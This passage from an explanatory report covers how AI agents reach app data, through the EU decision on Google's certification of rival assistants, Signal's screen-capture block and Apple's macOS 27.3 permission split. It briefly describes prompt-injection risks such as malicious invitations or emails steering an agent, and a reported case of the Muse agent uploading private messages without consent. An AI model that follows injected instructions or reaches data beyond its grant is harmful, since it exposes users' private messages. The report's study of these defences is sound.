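*Keeping the Gate* criticises the decision from the opposite direction. The five features that require certification are largely the ones a rival needs most, because they let an assistant understand the user's situation and act on it. Google, a competitor, will write the detailed conditions, approve the other certifiers and choose the body that hears appeals. Google can also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious and immediate harm to users. Some conditions are vague. For example, an assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", but no test yet defines "adequately".

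According to the analysis, the decision is also hard to reconcile with an earlier one about Apple, in which the Commission said that a gatekeeper may not decide which companies benefit from access. One possible explanation in the analysis is that the Commission sees AI agents as riskier than the headphones, watches and other connected devices in the Apple case. The attack experiments give that view some support, since an honest company's agent can still follow a stranger's instructions.

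Bologa proposes tests that would make the conditions more concrete. For example, an assistant asked to move a meeting could encounter a malicious invitation, an attempt to send data to an unapproved service, or a user who withdraws calendar permission halfway through. Independent certifiers would see which safeguards worked, and Gemini would face the same tests. This would address both the security concern and the suspicion that Google might hold rivals to a higher standard. But the tests would need regular updates, because an attack that fails against one version of a model may work against the next.

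The decision applies only in the EU, where about 60% of mobile users have an Android phone. Elsewhere, Google can keep reserving Computer Control for its own services.

### Signal's objection

The EU's approach relies mainly on the phone user's consent. Signal, whose app encrypts messages so that only the participants can read them, argues that this leaves out the other people in a conversation. If one participant lets an assistant read the screen, the assistant also receives the other participants' messages.

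On 20 November 2026, Whittaker announced that Signal would block such capture on phones. On iOS 27, the app prevents screenshots, and on Android it blocks them when it detects that an AI assistant is trying to read the screen. Klosowski (2026) welcomed the change in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Users get the change automatically with the update and can turn it off if they want to take screenshots.

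Signal had already done something similar on Windows in 2025 to keep its messages out of Recall, a Microsoft feature that regularly takes and stores screenshots. Signal has no equivalent protection on the Mac because, Whittaker writes, Apple offers no easy way to restrict AI access there without badly damaging the app for its users. Even on phones, the block covers only one channel, and an agent might still find messages in the phone's files.

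Whittaker demands that Apple, Google and Microsoft give developers a simple, documented way to exclude their apps from AI access, including screen reading, files and notifications, without making the apps less useful. She also demands better documentation. Signal's developers spent months investigating how the assistants on Android and iOS read app data because the companies had not explained it clearly.

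Whittaker also calls for tools to stop third-party agents such as Muse from reaching app data through the permissions users grant them, and says accessibility settings should not become "a skeleton key" for AI agents.

The accessibility tree is harder for an app to block than screenshots. Blocking screenshots mainly inconveniences people who want to take one, but if Signal removed its messages from the tree, blind users could no longer hear them. Android's accessibilityDataSensitive flag avoids this problem by hiding an element from an agent's service but not from TalkBack. On Windows, most programs can read the tree without requesting permission, and an app has no similar way to expose its content to a screen reader while hiding it from an agent.

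Other companies have different reasons to keep agents out. SC Media's *Signal blocks AI agents from accessing private messages* (2026) reports that Amazon, Walmart and several financial institutions are also setting up barriers to unauthorised AI bots. A bank may be liable for a payment that an agent made by mistake. A shop also has a commercial reason, because a customer whose agent goes straight to the cheapest item doesn't browse the other products. The European Commission expects app developers to benefit from assistants, which could bring them more customers, but a shop may not want those customers if the assistant controls how they shop.

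The two kinds of access in the EU decision differ in how much control they give app makers. With structured integration, app makers choose which tasks to offer. For screen automation, the Commission's description mentions only the user's consent, so an assistant might type a message into an app's window even if the app's maker had declined to offer a "send a message" task. Signal's proposed opt-out would prevent this, but a large shop could use the same opt-out to block an assistant that compares its prices with competitors' prices.

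### Apple's new permissions on the Mac

Apple's changes to the Mac in late 2026 began with access to files. In October, *Inc.* columnist Jason Aten reported that Muse had read and uploaded his private messages without his permission. Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, found Aten's account confusing. The messages are in a protected database, so Muse could have read them only with *Full Disk Access*, a permission that exposes almost every file on the Mac. According to Meta, the user also has to connect Muse to Messages, which Aten said he had declined to do.

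Shortly afterwards, Apple told developers that it would require "very explicit user action" for such access, and said that increasingly autonomous AI agents would make the risk greater. Heer thinks the notice was a response to the Muse story.

The second beta of macOS 27.3, released on 16 November, applied the same approach to controlling other apps by splitting the Mac's control permission into two categories. Hackett describes *Accessibility* as the category for assistive technologies and *System & App Protection Override* as the one for automation tools and other programs that need to control apps. An agent belongs in the second category.

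Apple's support page *If an app asks for Full Disk Access* explains how users can limit which apps an agent controls. A user who wants an agent to sort their email can add the agent to the list, click "Choose Apps" and select only Mail, which leaves the agent without permission to control Messages. The user also chooses whether the agent must ask each time before it controls Mail.

A user who wants the agent to work everywhere has to bypass the protections instead. The Mac then asks for separate confirmation that the agent will be able to do each of five things:

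- read, change, delete and export all the user's data
- see hidden and recently deleted photos
- browse websites as the user
- control the Mac, its apps and its settings
- monitor everything the user does

The user also has to enter a password. For screen readers and voice-control tools, the user gets a simpler choice between allowing and refusing access. Permissions granted before the update stay valid, according to Pogorelec, so the change mainly affects new agents and new users.

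Letting the user choose which apps an agent can access limits the damage from a prompt injection. An agent with access only to Mail can't search Messages for a password, even if a malicious email persuades it to try, but it could still forward the user's other emails. Choosing individual apps also makes some tasks harder to set up. An agent that plans a trip might need Mail, Calendar, Safari and Maps, and the user may not realise this until the agent can't continue.

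### Objections from Mac developers

*System & App Protection Override* (Tsai, 2026), a blog post that collects developers' reactions, shows that the change also affects apps outside AI. Matt Ronge complained that the warning makes remote-desktop apps look like malware. The developer of Maccy, a clipboard manager, explained that the app needs the permission only to simulate the keyboard shortcut for pasting. A user can limit which apps Maccy controls, but Maccy cannot request permission for that shortcut alone. Another developer, Wojciech Kulik, counted nine clicks to grant the permission and called some of the warnings false.

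The alerts are a further problem for agent developers, because an agent is most useful when it runs unattended. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, wrote that they kept him from leaving an agent to build apps on a Mac, even though the Mac held no private data.

Apple also added a menu bar indicator that appears whenever one app controls another through the new permission. The technology writer John Gruber, who otherwise praised the design, argued that the indicator could have the opposite of its intended effect. People who use several trusted tools see it almost constantly, so they may not notice when a program starts to do something unusual.

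Some of the problems concern missing information rather than too many warnings. Tsai (2026) points out in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* that an app could not tell the Mac which folders it needed or find out which ones the user had allowed, so its developer had to write instructions and hope the user followed them. Apple seems to have responded to part of this criticism. In *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*, Pandey (2026) reported on 4 December that apps can now request particular private folders. The update was still in beta then, so the rules for controlling other apps could also change.

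Heer raises the competition question that the EU has taken up with Google. Siri is built into Apple's system and has access to an app unless the user excludes it, whereas a rival has to get through the new warnings first. Heer doesn't think Apple's motive is to protect Siri, but even a rival that people trust more would struggle to compete. Apple can reply that it is responsible for Siri's behaviour and can't control what an outside agent does with the data. Both points hold whatever Apple intends, and they would apply equally to Google and Gemini.

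### Who counts as a user of assistive technology

Google and Apple both make exceptions for assistive software so that these restrictions don't burden disabled people. This works well for screen readers, whose purpose is clear, but AI agents are harder to classify. Someone who can't use their hands might ask an agent to order groceries, and someone else might use the same agent because they are busy. On Android, voice-control software qualifies as an accessibility tool, but an assistant that takes one spoken request and plans the taps itself does not, even if it would spare someone who can't use their hands a long series of commands.

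A blind journalist might need the security of Advanced Protection and also want an agent that can describe and operate an app whose buttons have no labels. The journalist can't have both through the accessibility service unless Google verifies the agent as an accessibility tool. Accepting more agents as accessibility tools would help this user but would also give malware makers a new way to disguise their apps, so Google would need a reliable way to check the apps that apply.

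Developers of assistive apps can ask Apple for an *entitlement*, an authorisation that gives their new users the same experience as before macOS 27.3. Pogorelec reports that the assistive apps Apple already knows about keep their existing behaviour without an entitlement, and that Apple hasn't yet published further details. A small developer with a new kind of assistive tool therefore can't be sure of qualifying.

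Screenshot blocking can also affect people who rely on assistive software. When Signal blocked Recall in 2025, it warned about the effect on accessibility tools and objected that people who care about privacy should not have to give up accessibility. It therefore let users turn the block off, although doing so also exposed their messages to Recall.

Agents could give companies a new reason to label their controls properly. A shop that follows OpenAI's advice and adds ARIA labels so that Atlas can find its checkout button also makes that button usable with a screen reader. But a shop that wants to keep agents out has a reason to remove labels or make them misleading. This might barely affect an agent that works from screenshots, but it would stop blind customers from buying anything. The audit that followed the same Android apps over time ended in March 2021, too early to show whether agents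 have pushed developers in either direction.
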